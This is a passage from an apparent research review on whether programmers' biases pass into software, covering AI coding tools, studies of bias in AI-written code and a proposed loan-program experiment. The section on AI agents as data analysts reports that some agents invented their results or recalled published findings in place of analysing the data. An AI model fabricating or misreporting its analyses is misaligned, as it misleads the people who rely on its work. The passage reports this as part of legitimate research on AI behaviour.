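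Broader figures are lower than Google's. On GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, AI agents started more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. (An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, and a pull request is a proposed change to a program.) More than 15,000 professional developers estimated AI's share of new code for JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), and Cross (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*, puts the result at 47%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that 16.8% of pull requests had traces left by AI tools in the second quarter of 2026, up from 10.3% in the first. Code copied from a chatbot leaves no trace,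 so the true share was probably higher.

AI adds a step between a programmer's habits and the program. Let W be the instruction that a person writes and A the AI system that carries it out. The bias of the first draft is then

B(M(D, W, A))

The programmer's traits and context, P and C, no longer shape the draft directly. They can still affect how the programmer words W and whether they accept the draft or send it back. The AI may also favour some people over others no matter who uses it.

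Reviewing takes up a growing part of the work. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed records from 718 firms. They found that agents raised coding productivity, but that reviews then took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision.

### Accepting code because it runs

Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, adapted the earlier field study of developers at work to people who use AI. They watched seven students and seven professionals for an hour each as the participants worked on their own projects and thought aloud. All used a chatbot, most often ChatGPT.

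The researchers recorded 2,013 actions and judged that 983 of them (48.8%) involved a cognitive bias. Of the 808 actions that involved AI, 456 (56.4%) were biased, compared with 527 of the other 1,205 (43.7%). The paper's abstract wrongly describes the 56.4% as the share of biased actions that involved AI, which is 46.4% (456 of 983).

These were the most frequent categories among the AI-related actions:

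| Category | What the developer does | Actions | Later reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant gratification | Takes a quick solution despite later costs | 156 | 29.5% |
| Suggester preference | Trusts a suggestion because a machine made it | 102 | 21.6% |
| Familiarity preference | Sticks to known tools and approaches | 89 | 28.1% |
| Memory bias | Relies on whatever is recent or easy to recall | 80 | 32.5% |
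| Belief confirmation | Picks what fits an existing belief | 77 | 33.8% |
| Fixation | Clings to a first assumption | 76 | 43.4% |

One professional building a dashboard did not want to deal with HTML, the language of web pages, so he asked ChatGPT for a version entirely in Python and pasted it in without reading it. When it failed, he did the same with another AI tool until a version ran without errors, which took seven minutes.

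The gap between 56.4% and 43.7% doesn't show that AI makes people more biased, because the participants chose when to use it and may have done so for the parts they found hard. The categories also tend to widen the gap, since people can trust a machine's suggestions too much only when a machine makes them. Fourteen actions counted as "humanization", which includes thanking the chatbot, though that is hardly an error of judgement. When Zhou and colleagues used the ten categories from the earlier field study instead, 47.1% of all actions were biased, almost the same as the 45.7% among developers without AI.

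The biggest change from the earlier study is in how often participants reversed biased actions. Developers without AI reversed 80% of their biased actions and 31% of the rest. In the new study, participants reversed 29.8% of the biased AI-related actions and, by subtraction, 29.0% of the unbiased ones. The bias labels may not identify real mistakes, but mistakes may also survive because developers accept code that runs. For example, a query that leaves out every applicant without a card account runs without errors, so a developer in a hurry sees no reason to undo it.

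Seven participants tended to give the AI demanding work, such as debugging or coming up with ideas, and the other seven gave it routine work. At the bank, a programmer who asks only for a loop that reads the records still picks the target and the cut-off, while one who asks for "a model that approves loans" leaves both to the AI. How programmers divide the work could therefore determine whether their own habits or the AI's shape the choices that the specification leaves open, though Zhou and colleagues did not compare the finished programs.

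### Five ways to ask the same question

Because the analysts in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) were AI agents, the researchers could assign them attitudes at random, which Borjas and Breznau could not do with their human analysts. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and a definition of the quantity to estimate, then chose its own methods and wrote its own code.

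There were three datasets: the football records from the red-card study, a trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down, and American election surveys. The hypothesis for the surveys was that people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their ideology more closely. The agents ran on four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Qwen3 Coder 480B) and worked under one of five prompts:

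- a neutral request for a rigorous analysis
- the same request, plus a statement that the agent suspects the hypothesis is false
- the same request, plus a statement that the agent is already convinced the hypothesis is true
- a request to search exhaustively for the strongest defensible evidence in favour
- the fourth prompt, plus orders to keep this out of the report and to reach the goal by any means

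In early trials, some agents invented their results, and others recalled the published red-card findings instead of analysing the data. The researchers therefore had another AI, also Claude Sonnet 4.5, audit the full record of every run. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed.

The share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported was higher under the last prompt than under the sceptical one, by between 34 percentage points (for the television question) and 66 (for the programming trial). The difference between the sceptical and convinced prompts, which mainly state an expectation, was modest. This agrees with the many-analyst studies of humans, in which expectations barely predicted results.

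The design avoids the dispute over how to adjust for academic discipline, because an AI model has the same abilities at the start of every run, and the researcher decides which prompt it gets. Apart from chance, the prompt is then the only thing that can make the average results differ, so the effect of the prompt is simply

(share supporting under prompt 1) − (share supporting under prompt 2)

The audit weakens this advantage a little, because it removes runs after the prompt has affected them. It rejected 21% of the runs with the sceptical prompt and 57% of those with the most extreme one. Suppose 100 agents get the extreme prompt. Sixty search aggressively and all support the hypothesis, as do 10 of the other 40, so the share in support is 70%. If the audit removes 50 of the aggressive runs, the share among the remaining 50 is 40%. The 70% reflects the effect of the prompt, and the 40%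 is what a reader would see after a good review. Bertran and colleagues found that the audit narrowed the gaps between prompts but didn't close them.

The gaps of 34 to 66 points are not evidence of bias transfer, however, because the last two prompts replace the neutral request with instructions such as using one-sided tests and presenting the most supportive analysis as the main one. An agent that follows these instructions has done what its user asked. The sceptical and convinced prompts are a better test, though even the sceptical one tells the agent to expect to reject the hypothesis unless the evidence is overwhelming. This higher standard of proof can change the verdict without changing the estimate. Consistent with this, the p-values under these two prompts were almost indistinguishable from those under the neutral one.

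In terms of the formula, Bertran and colleagues randomised W. They did not test whether people's beliefs affect the W that they write, and few programmers would tell an AI to get a result by any means. A more likely route is repetition. If an agent supports a hypothesis in 20% of runs, someone who stops at the first welcome answer will get one within five tries with probability

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

That person's wording could be perfectly neutral. The bias would come from deciding which draft to keep.

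A more detailed specification leaves less room for this. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents one human team's documented method from the red-card study, and allowed them to depart from it where they saw a reason, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's estimate.

### Instructions that users don't see

Developers who build a product on a language model usually give it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that users normally can't read. *Position is Power* (2025) compares the effects of putting information about demographic groups in the system prompt and in the user's message. All six commercial models tested described groups in more biased terms when the information was in the system prompt, and the difference was greater for larger models. In 40 resource-allocation scenarios, the system prompt could also push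 the models' rankings further from their usual order.

Suppose the bank adds a chatbot that advises applicants and tells staff whose application to handle first. One developer puts "the customer is a pensioner" in the system prompt, because the software already stores it there. Another puts it in the customer's message. Both would probably consider this a technical detail, yet it might change how the chatbot treats the pensioner. The experiments measure how much such a choice could matter (Bₖ), but not whether developers with different backgrounds choose differently (qₚ).

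### Leading questions for machines

AI systems learn from text written by people, so they may respond to the cues that trigger people's cognitive biases. Sovrano, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?*, tested this with about 2,400 dilemmas from software engineering. Each dilemma has two versions, and in both the model must choose between two options. One version adds a cue that favours the worse option without changing the logic of the problem. For example, the cue might describe storing passwords unprotected as "so much easier to manage, right?" The researchers translated both versions into a formal logic language and kept only pairs in which the same steps led to the same answer.

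Their measure is

sensitivity = pairs in which the model changes its choice / all pairs

The tests covered GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 Nano, two Llama models and a version of DeepSeek R1. Average sensitivity ranged from 5.9% for anchoring to 35.3% for hindsight bias (judging a past decision by how it turned out). For five of the eight biases, sensitivity was higher on more complex dilemmas. From the simplest dilemmas to the most complex, it rose by 34 percentage points for confirmation bias but fell by 17 for hindsight bias.

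These averages depend heavily on the questions. Three AI models wrote most of the dilemmas, starting from 16 that the researchers had written. Every model tested had an anchoring sensitivity above 11% on the dilemmas that DeepSeek wrote, but close to zero on those by the other two, so the average of 5.9% describes neither set well. DeepSeek may have written subtler cues or less careful dilemmas. The models chose between two options in words rather than writing code, so the results don't show that the cues would change a program.

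In a follow-up study in April 2026, Sovrano and colleagues looked for ways to make the same six models less sensitive. Asking a model to reason step by step didn't help; sensitivity was 16.1%, compared with 12.9% for an ordinary prompt. Warning it about cognitive biases and telling it to act as an unbiased engineer lowered sensitivity to 8.3%, but the improvement was not statistically significant for any single bias. The most effective method was to have the model state the relevant good practice, such as "log meaningfully", before it decided. Combined with a warning, this roughly halved sensitivity, to 6.3%. Hindsight bias was the exception and sometimes got worse, perhaps because a model given the outcome in its prompt can pick good practices that justify it.

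Such cues may be fairly rare in practice. Sovrano and colleagues searched 5,269 coding requests that real developers had sent to ChatGPT and confirmed an explicit cue in 97 (1.84%). This is a minimum, since they reviewed only requests that software had flagged. Some of the cues were very mild. One developer asked for "more exciting" styling on a web page, which counts as a framing effect, though the developer probably just wanted that styling.

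### Code that gives points for gender

The tests most relevant to users check whether AI-written programs treat groups differently. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, asked nine models to complete functions that score job applicants, university applicants or patients. The models included versions of Llama, CodeLlama, Qwen and DeepSeek, none with more than 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. The prompts didn't mention fairness. A program counted as biased if it added or subtracted points for a sensitive attribute, with a rule such as

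`if gender == "male": score += 1`

On average, 64% of the programs were biased when the models wrote code directly and 40% when they reasoned first. Reasoning made biased rules less common but no less severe. It also lowered the code's average quality score from 0.72 to 0.59, although this score comes from a tool that inspects code without running it. Reasoning reduced bias here, but Sovrano and colleagues found that it had the opposite effect on cognitive biases. One possible explanation is that reasoning helps a model notice that gender is irrelevant, but also gives it more chances to build on a misleading hint in the question.

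The 64% figure depends partly on the prompts and on how Sun and colleagues define bias. The prompts supplied half-written code in which attributes such as gender and race were already inputs, which strongly suggested using them. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's functions were much less biased with respect to sex when it could choose which attributes to use than when the prompt implied that it should use them all. Sun and colleagues also count any difference in points as bias, whichever group it favours. A university admissions program that gives extra points to applicants from poor families would therefore count as biased, although many people think there is a good reason to give them.

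Explicit rules are also easy for a reviewer to spot. In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models, including GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, to write programs that train a predictive model on data about credit, crime, employment and similar subjects. The language models could use any of the attributes listed. They kept a given sensitive attribute, such as race, sex or age, as an input in about 88% of these programs, compared with about 59% when asked for explicit if-statements.

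The models were selective about which attributes they kept. Llama 3.3 70B kept 89% of the sensitive ones but only 11% of the useless ones the researchers had added, such as a person's favourite colour. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, the AI always treated sensitive attributes as ordinary predictors and never used them to correct for unfairness.

This is only a risk of discrimination, as Bui and colleagues describe it, because they did not measure how the trained models treat people. Removing race from the inputs doesn't guarantee a fair model, and it made little difference in the multiverse analysis of census data. One task was to predict insurance charges, and age is plainly useful for that. Still, a lender who uses a customer's race needs a reason, and none of the sampled programs included one.

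These experiments had no human comparison group, so they show that AI-written programs can discriminate, but not that they discriminate more than programs written by people. The AI would be an improvement if human programmers given the same prompts kept race and sex 95% of the time, but it would be adding bias if they kept them 30% of the time.

The results may not apply to the best current models either, because most of the models tested for cognitive and social bias were small or inexpensive. Sovrano and colleagues say that more capable models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, might be more or less sensitive. They estimate that running their full set of tests on one such model would cost $3,000 to $8,000, which is cheap for the field, so the missing tests should be easy to run.

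### Whose bias is it?

Suppose the bank's programmer asks an AI for a loan model, and the AI writes code that treats a missing credit history as a bad one. The AI probably learned this from programs that people wrote. One could call this biased training data, which is the familiar explanation of algorithmic bias, or a programmer's bias passed on through the AI.

Whether the AI's habit of treating missing histories as bad counts as programmer bias or data bias depends on the system in question. For the bank's program, it is programmer bias, because the bank's data are its own records, which contain no instruction to treat missing histories that way. Human programmers also pick up habits from other people's code and conversation, and nobody would reclassify those habits as data. For the company that trained the AI, however, the habit is a product of its training data, and LeCun's explanation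 of PULSE applies.

It is less clear that the habit is a cognitive bias, since that term refers to errors in human judgement. Sovrano and colleagues leave open whether the models reproduce biases in human text or take shortcuts because their computing power is limited. The two causes could call for different remedies, since cleaner training text might reduce the biases copied from people but would do little about the shortcuts.

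The habit isn't evidence about the programmer. If two programmers give the same AI the same instruction and both accept the result, their programs will differ only by chance, even if one programmer is prejudiced. The choice of AI could matter more than the choice of programmer. In Bui and colleagues' tests, the share of sensitive attributes a model kept ranged from 71% for Gemma 3 27B to 99% for CodeGemma 7B. A programmer who picks a model because it is cheap or familiar is making a design choice that could affect applicants, probably without thinking of it as one.

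### Many programmers, few models

Developers' choices of AI coding tools are fairly concentrated. In JetBrains' 2026 survey, 39% of respondents used Claude Code and 31% used it as their main AI coding tool (Bogdanov, *AI Coding Agents*). The figures were 21% for GitHub Copilot and 16% for Codex (JetBrains, 2026).

Imagine five banks whose programs each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five reject the same person is

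0.1⁵ = 1 in 100,000

If the same AI wrote the same faulty rule for all five banks, a good applicant has a 1 in 10 chance of being rejected by all of them. Each bank still rejects 10% of good applicants, so an audit of any one bank would find nothing new. But the rejections now fall on a smaller group of people who can't borrow from any of the five, rather than on many people who each have to try a second bank.

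Real cases will fall between these extremes. Banks have different data and write different prompts, and an AI can give different answers to the same prompt. But programs don't fail independently. Knight and Leveson found this with programs written by people, and Ron and colleagues found it when they repeated the experiment with AI. Using several AI models might help, but not with a tendency they share. For example, all ten models Bui and colleagues tested kept most of the sensitive attributes.

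Bias transfer is a poor measure of this problem because it leaves out habits that all programmers share. But a shared habit is easier to correct than thousands of separate ones. If a popular model's developer trains it to check what a missing credit history means, every bank that uses the new version could benefit. Programs the old version wrote will still keep running until somebody replaces them.

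## How could bias transfer be tested properly?

Johansen and colleagues set three requirements for research on bias transfer: measure a bias in the programmer, build that measurement into a realistic programming task, and check the finished program for the same bias. Neither of the direct experiments meets all three. In the letter puzzle, nobody wrote a program, so one answer was used to measure both the participant's bias and the program's. In the field experiment, the engineers wrote programs that predicted maths scores, but the test of their own bias was about gender and careers.

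A better experiment could concentrate on one specific bias, such as the belief that people without a credit history are bad borrowers.

### A loan program with a gap in the instructions

The participants should be working programmers. Cowgill and colleagues recruited freelancers by creating a private job listing and randomly inviting machine learning engineers in the United States who had at least 18 months' experience and charged between $20 and $80. The same approach would work here. Each programmer would get what looks like an ordinary paid job writing a program that predicts who will repay a loan, using the records of 10,000 past applicants.

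| Credit history | Applicants | Share who repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 6,000 | 90% |
| Bad | 2,000 | 50% |
| Blank | 2,000 | 80% |

Applicants with a credit history also repaid 80% of the time overall, so a blank is neither a good sign nor a bad one. The specification asks for accurate predictions but doesn't mention blanks. Suppose nothing else in the records helps to predict repayment. If the programmer treats "blank" as a category of its own, the program predicts 80% for these applicants, which is correct. If the programmer counts blanks as bad, the program can't tell the two groups apart and predicts

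(0.8 × 2,000 + 0.5 × 2,000) / 4,000 = 65%

for everyone in them. That is 15 points too low for people without a credit history, even though the data are clean.

The specification should have several gaps like this, and before hiring anybody, the researchers should use a multiverse analysis to find out how much each one matters. The analysis doesn't have to cover every combination of choices. When Simson and colleagues used a random 1% of their 61,440 combinations, their estimates of how much each choice mattered had a correlation of 0.996 with those from the full set. The small sample was much worse at ranking the minor choices, but an experimenter only needs to identify the major ones.

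Some programmers will notice a gap and ask the client about it. Everyone who asks should get the same reply, such as "use your judgement", and the researchers should record who asked.

Real lending records aren't clean, so the researchers would have to simulate them, and would therefore also know the right answers. Before anyone uses the simulated records, a statistician from outside the team should check that they are clean and that a programmer could write an unbiased program from them. The repayment rates should also be realistic. Otherwise, a programmer who knows from experience that certain borrowers often default could be scored as biased for a belief that is accurate for real banks.

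To measure the bias in the person, the researchers could send out a survey some weeks earlier and ask, among many other things, how many of 100 applicants without a credit history would repay. A programmer who answers 65 is 15 points too low. The researchers then run the finished program on 20,000 new applicants and calculate

average predicted repayment − average actual repayment

for those without a credit history. The two errors are in the same units, so it is easy to compare a programmer with their program.

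The researchers should also run an audit in which they delete each applicant's credit history and record how the prediction changes. In a fair program, the prediction drops from 90% to 80% for applicants with a good history and rises from 50% to 80% for those with a bad one. Since there are three times as many good histories as bad ones, the average change is zero. In a program that counts blanks as bad, the average prediction falls by about 19 points. The audit shows that the blank itself changes the prediction, and comparing the prediction with actual repayments shows that it is wrong.

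### Data and context

A computer should randomly assign each programmer to clean or skewed data and, separately, to a neutral or slanted context. The skewed file could leave out 1,200 of the 1,600 applicants who had no credit history and repaid, so that only half of the remaining applicants without a credit history repaid. The final test would use representative applicants for every programmer.

The context is harder to design, because anything that tells programmers how to do the job is part of the specification. One solution is for the page that explains the file format to show three applicants, clearly labeled as invented. In the slanted version, the applicant with a blank credit history defaults on the loan, while the neutral version doesn't show whether anyone repaid. An invented applicant is no evidence about real ones, but may still come to mind when the programmer decides how to handle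 a blank. Researchers could instead vary an example in a software manual or a default setting in a coding tool.

Sovrano and colleagues used similar pairs to test AI systems. To check that the slanted page doesn't hint at how to treat blanks, researchers could ask other programmers to read both versions and say whether either one does.

Let Bᵢ be the number of points by which programmer i's program underestimates applicants without a credit history. Dᵢ is 1 if the programmer got skewed data and 0 otherwise, and Cᵢ is 1 if the context was slanted and 0 otherwise. The regression is

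Bᵢ = β₀ + β₁Dᵢ + β₂Cᵢ + β₃DᵢCᵢ + εᵢ

where εᵢ covers everything else that makes one program differ from another. Suppose that 20% of programmers count blanks as bad in the neutral context and 40% do so in the slanted one. The average underestimates would then be:

| | Neutral context | Slanted context |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 3 points | 6 points |
| Skewed data | 30 points | 30 points |

- β₀ = 3 is the average bias with clean data and a neutral context. It includes habits that programmers share, so it isn't evidence of bias transfer.
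- β₁ = 27 is the effect of skewed data in a neutral context.
- β₂ = 3 is the effect of the slanted context with clean data, which is the bias transfer.
- β₃ = −3 is the interaction, the difference between the context's effect with skewed data and its effect with clean data.

In this example, the slanted context has no effect when the data are skewed. The skewed file makes people without a credit history look exactly like people with a bad one, so it makes no difference whether the programmer separates them. An experiment that used only skewed data would miss the bias transfer. In other tasks the interaction could be positive, for example if programmers are less likely to question skewed data that agree with the invented applicant.

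Interactions are hard to detect. With equal groups, the standard error of β₃ is about 1.4 times that of β₂, so detecting an interaction takes twice as many people as detecting a β₂ of the same size.

The researchers also have to decide whether to allow AI coding tools. A ban would make the job unrealistic, but if a tool generates the code that handles blanks, that code may reflect the tool's defaults instead of the programmer's habit. The simplest option would be to give everyone the same tool and record their prompts and the suggestions they accept.

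### What can replace random backgrounds?

Researchers can't randomly assign programmers to work in a bank for ten years, but they could match each programmer from a bank with one from another industry who has similar experience and the same score on a coding test. This makes the comparison fairer, but only for the traits they measured. The bank programmers might also be more used to messy records, for instance, which would affect how they handle blanks.

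The beliefs from the earlier survey are more specific. If Pᵢ is the number of points by which programmer i underestimated applicants without a credit history, the researchers can add γPᵢ to the regression. A γ of 0.2 would mean that programmers who were 15 points more pessimistic wrote programs that were, on average, 3 points more biased. But pessimistic programmers might also be less careful, which could produce the same result.

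Randomly assigning programmers to tasks helps to rule this out. Suppose the survey also asks about self-employed people. Half of the programmers get a file with blanks in the credit history column, and the other half get one with blanks in the employer column, where self-employed people have nothing to enter. If programmers' beliefs carry over into their programs, their view of people without a credit history should predict bias in programs for the first file much better than in programs for the second. Carelessness should affect both kinds of program. Such a result wouldn't prove that the belief causes the bias, but any other cause would have to be something about the programmer that is specific to credit histories.

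Researchers can also randomise whether a result agrees with a person's belief. Ferman and Finamor did this in their coding test for job candidates. They first showed every candidate six trials in which a type of teaching programme had raised test scores, and over 87% of candidates then predicted a similar benefit for a new trial. In the data for that trial, the number 99 stood for a missing score. Candidates who overlooked this found that the programme either helped or harmed pupils, depending on which file they had received, although its true effect was about zero. At the bank, researchers could plant a bug that makes people without a credit history look either worse or better than they are, and see which version programmers fix more often.

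Since the candidates wanted jobs, Ferman and Finamor had to make sure nobody was disadvantaged. Every candidate analysed both kinds of file, in a random order, and could correct earlier answers before submitting them. The researchers used the original answers, and the recruiters used the corrected ones. In the loan experiment, bonuses should depend on how a program compares with others written from the same data, so that programmers don't lose money for receiving the skewed file.

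### How many programmers?

The percentages in the loan example are invented, so they can't determine the size of the experiment. The closest available estimate comes from the letter puzzle, where the share of balance explanations was 28.3% in the control group and 43.2% after the balance story. Suppose the slanted page increases the share of programmers who count blanks as bad by the same amount. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, each group needs

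n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.283 × 0.717 + 0.432 × 0.568) / (0.432 − 0.283)² ≈ 158

people. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The two products measure how much the results vary within each group, and the denominator is the square of the difference. The letter puzzle had only 46 and 44 people in these groups, which gave it about a one in three chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

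Four groups of 158 make 632 programmers. Paying each of them $50 an hour for six hours would cost about $190,000. Even 632 programmers may be too few, because the first estimate of an effect is often too high. If the true increase is half as large as estimated, each group needs about 610 people.

As effects get smaller, the sample needed to detect them quickly becomes impractically large. In Ferman and Finamor's main sample, 7.8% of candidates noticed the error when it led to the expected result, and they estimate that an unexpected result raised this share by 1.4 percentage points. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 6,100 people in each to detect that difference reliably. They had 788 in total and got a borderline result (p = 0.051) by using both answers from each candidate.

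Running the programs on more applicants doesn't solve the problem. If a programmer counts blanks as bad, all of the program's predictions for people without a credit history reflect that one decision. For n programmers whose programs each make m predictions, the variance of the group's average error is roughly

s² / n + w² / (n × m)

where s is the standard deviation between programs and w is the standard deviation between applicants within a program. Let s be 10 points and w be 40. For one programmer and a million predictions, the variance is 100 + 0.0016, so the group's average is still uncertain by about 10 points. For 100 programmers with 20,000 predictions each, it is 1 + 0.0008. Doubling the number of predictions removes almost nothing, while doubling the number of programmers halves the total.

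A researcher who treated those two million predictions as independent would calculate a standard error of about 0.03 points instead of 1, and would find "significant" differences almost everywhere. The safe method is to calculate one value of B for each program and analyse those values. In their registered plan, Cowgill and colleagues correctly count 464 programmers as 464 observations. If programmers work in teams or discuss the task, even this count is too high, and the researchers should randomise whole teams and count each team once.

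### The average, the spread and the responsible choice

A slanted context might increase the spread of the programs' errors without changing their average, in which case β₂ would be zero. Researchers can test for greater spread by replacing Bᵢ in the regression with each program's distance from its group's median. They should also train each model several times from different random starting points and average the results, so they don't mistake chance for a difference between programmers.

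Fixing design choices one at a time can show which one causes an effect. Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, had 146 teams estimate how an American immigration policy affected full-time work, then repeat the task twice under tighter rules. When the teams could choose their own methods, the middle half of their estimates covered 3.1 percentage points. When they had to use the same research design, that range rose to 4.0 points, largely because some teams didn't follow the instructions. When they also received pre-cleaned data, it fell to 2.4. This suggests that data cleaning matters a lot, although the reduction in variance was not statistically significant.

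Researchers can test how much a design choice contributes to bias transfer by changing the code directly, which is easier than relying on people to follow instructions. For example, they could edit every program in both groups to treat blanks as a separate category, then rerun them. If the difference between the slanted and neutral groups falls from 3 points to 1, the handling of blanks accounted for two-thirds of the effect. The main regression should still leave design choices out, since controlling for them would hide any bias that passes through them. When two choices interact, the result can depend on which one researchers change first, so they should also test changing both together.

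Researchers should also save every draft, because the final code doesn't show what a programmer tried and rejected. *A System for Quantifying Data Science Workflows with Fine-Grained Procedural Logging* (2024) describes a way to record analysts' work in detail, and asks whether a different data scientist would have reached a different conclusion. Drafts could show whether programmers counted blanks as bad from the start or only after seeing some results.

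### Guarding against wishful analysis

The researchers should register their plan before the first programmer starts. The plan should name β₂ as the main result, predict its direction, and specify the sample size and the rules for excluding people. Ferman and Finamor's study shows why this matters. They had planned to use only each candidate's first answer, which gave a difference of 1.0 percentage point and a p-value of 0.30 on the one-sided test they had registered. They later added the second answer because it turned out to make the estimate more precise. They explain this openly and their reasoning is sensible, but the result using both answers is weaker evidence than if they had planned to use both.

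Anyone who classifies programmers' choices or explanations should not know which group the programmers were in. Two people should classify them independently, as Zhou and colleagues did with developers' actions, and the researchers should report how often the two agreed before they discussed their differences. Even blinded judgements can be unreliable. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics judged 40 analyses for serious errors, without knowing that AI agents had written them. Their agreement was only 0.30, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. This is a good reason to base the main result on the programs' predictions, which a computer can score.

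Programmers who guess that the study is about bias will probably take more care with blanks, which would hide the effect. Johansen and colleagues called theirs a "Study of natural language in programming" and surrounded the important question with irrelevant ones. Researchers running the loan experiment could do something similar, then ask participants what they thought it was about and explain its real purpose. The main analysis should include the people who guessed correctly, because if the slanted page makes people suspicious, excluding them would leave two groups that are no longer comparable. For the same reason, the researchers should report how many programmers in each group never finished.

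### A rehearsal with AI agents

Researchers could rehearse the experiment with AI agents before paying anyone to take part. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, an agent needed about 15 minutes and $1.68 to test 100 statistical models and choose one, so 600 runs would cost about $1,000. A rehearsal might reveal an accidental hint in the slanted page, a fault in the scoring code or a way of handling blanks that the researchers hadn't considered. It should use newly simulated records, because some agents tested by Bertran and colleagues recalled published findings instead of analysing the data.

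AI agents can't replace the programmers, though. Two studies assigned agents beliefs about immigration, gave them the data from the many-analyst study of immigration and social policy, and got opposite results. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* found that the gap between agents with pro- and anti-immigration beliefs was 72% as large as the corresponding gap between human teams. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) told Claude Code and Codex that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The average estimate barely moved for either agent, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. The agents also didn't favour the design choices that distinguished anti-immigration researchers from neutral ones.

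The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. One compared opposing beliefs and made each agent pick a single result to report, while the other compared one belief with none and averaged all the models each agent ran. But a researcher using agents to rehearse a study of human analysts could have got either answer. An agent also has no background to carry over. Telling it in a prompt that it is a former banker doesn't give it ten years' experience of watching loans go bad.

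### What would count against bias transfer?

A small experiment will often produce a β₂ that isn't statistically significant even if the effect is real, so that result alone would not rule out bias transfer. The researchers should decide in advance on the smallest effect that would matter to borrowers, say 3 points. The result counts against bias transfer if the whole 95% confidence interval for β₂ lies between −3 and 3. Ruling out an effect this way can take more programmers than detecting one. If the standard deviation between programs is 10 points and the true effect is zero, an 80% chance of getting such an interval requires about 234 programmers in each of the two groups with clean data.

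The result would mean little if programmers had skipped the page with the invented applicants, or if every way of treating blanks had led to the same predictions. The researchers can check the first by asking participants what they remember, and the second with the multiverse analysis.

Several other results would count against the hypothesis. Programmers in the slanted group might count blanks as bad more often in their first drafts but correct this during testing, so that the finished programs are equally fair. The context would then have affected the programmers but not the finished programs. The slanted context might also make programs vary more without making them more biased on average. If an effect appeared only among programmers who thought the invented applicant was a hint from the client, the most likely explanation would be that they misunderstood the specification.

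A precise estimate of γ close to zero would be the most damaging result for the bias transfer hypothesis. The hypothesis would also be weakened if programmers' beliefs about people without a credit history predicted bias against the self-employed just as well as their beliefs about the self-employed did, since that would suggest a general trait such as carelessness.

One failed experiment would count only against the transfer of this belief, or the effect of this context, in this kind of task. Supporters could reasonably reply that another bias might transfer, but they should name it and test it. They should also agree beforehand that the manipulation is a fair test, so that they can't explain a failure away, as Johansen and colleagues did with the order story.

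## What reduces bias that comes from programmers?

Remedies for bias can work even when its cause is in doubt. For example, a bank can fix a form that rejects the name García without knowing why the programmer wrote it that way. Remedies can change the instructions programmers are given, their habits, the checks on the program or the organisation around it.

### Writing the choices down

The most direct remedy is to settle in the specification what programmers would otherwise settle for themselves. For the bank's loan program, it might include decisions like these:

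| Open question | Written answer | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| What should the model predict? | Full repayment within five years | Lending managers |
| What does a blank credit history mean? | Nothing by itself, so make it a separate category | Data scientist, from the records |
| Who gets a loan? | Anyone with at least a 75% chance of repaying | Lending managers, from the cost of a default |
| Can two applicants share a phone number? | Yes | Staff who deal with applicants |

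A data scientist is the right person to find out from the records how often people without a credit history repay. But the records can't determine how many good applicants the bank should turn away to avoid one default. That decision trades some people's interests against others', so a manager who will have to defend it should make it.

Fairness requirements don't help if they are too vague to test. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) gives the example of a rule that a loan system must treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". A programmer can't test this, and taken literally it would stop the bank from looking at income. A better requirement would be that the average predicted repayment rate for people without a credit history must be within 3 percentage points of their actual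 rate.

The best evidence for changing the specification comes from the hospital program, where a new prediction target removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients. Giving people stricter instructions is less reliable. Huntington-Klein and Portner's teams disagreed more when told to use the same research design, partly because some didn't comply.

A written rule can also be wrong. If the specification requires programmers to treat a blank credit history as a bad one, they will all write the same biased program. Bias transfer will be zero, but applicants without a credit history will be worse off than if some programmers had made their own choice. A multiverse analysis can show which choices matter enough to check before they are written into the specification.

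### A story and a toolkit

Training and reminders are meant to change the programmer. In Cowgill and colleagues' field experiment, a reminder mainly reduced variance, and a technical guide helped only the engineers who understood it. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible Data Science*, compared a motivating story with a software tool. They recruited twelve data scientists with at least five years' experience and didn't mention responsible practice in the invitation.

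Each participant first spent about an hour building a model without special help. In a second session, at least a day later, six of them received instructions that included a short story about unfair treatment. For the credit task, the story described lenders making unfair offers to women. The other six used Aequitas, an open-source toolkit that measures how a model's results differ between groups. Everyone worked with credit records in one session and census records in the other, in random order.

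Dong and colleagues counted how many of twelve responsible practices each person followed, such as exploring subgroups or auditing the model for bias. They measured fairness as the ratio between two groups' false discovery rates. A false discovery rate is the proportion of a model's positive predictions that are wrong. If it is 20% for women and 10% for men, the ratio is 2. Equal rates give a ratio of 1.

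| Average | Before story | With story | Before Aequitas | With Aequitas |
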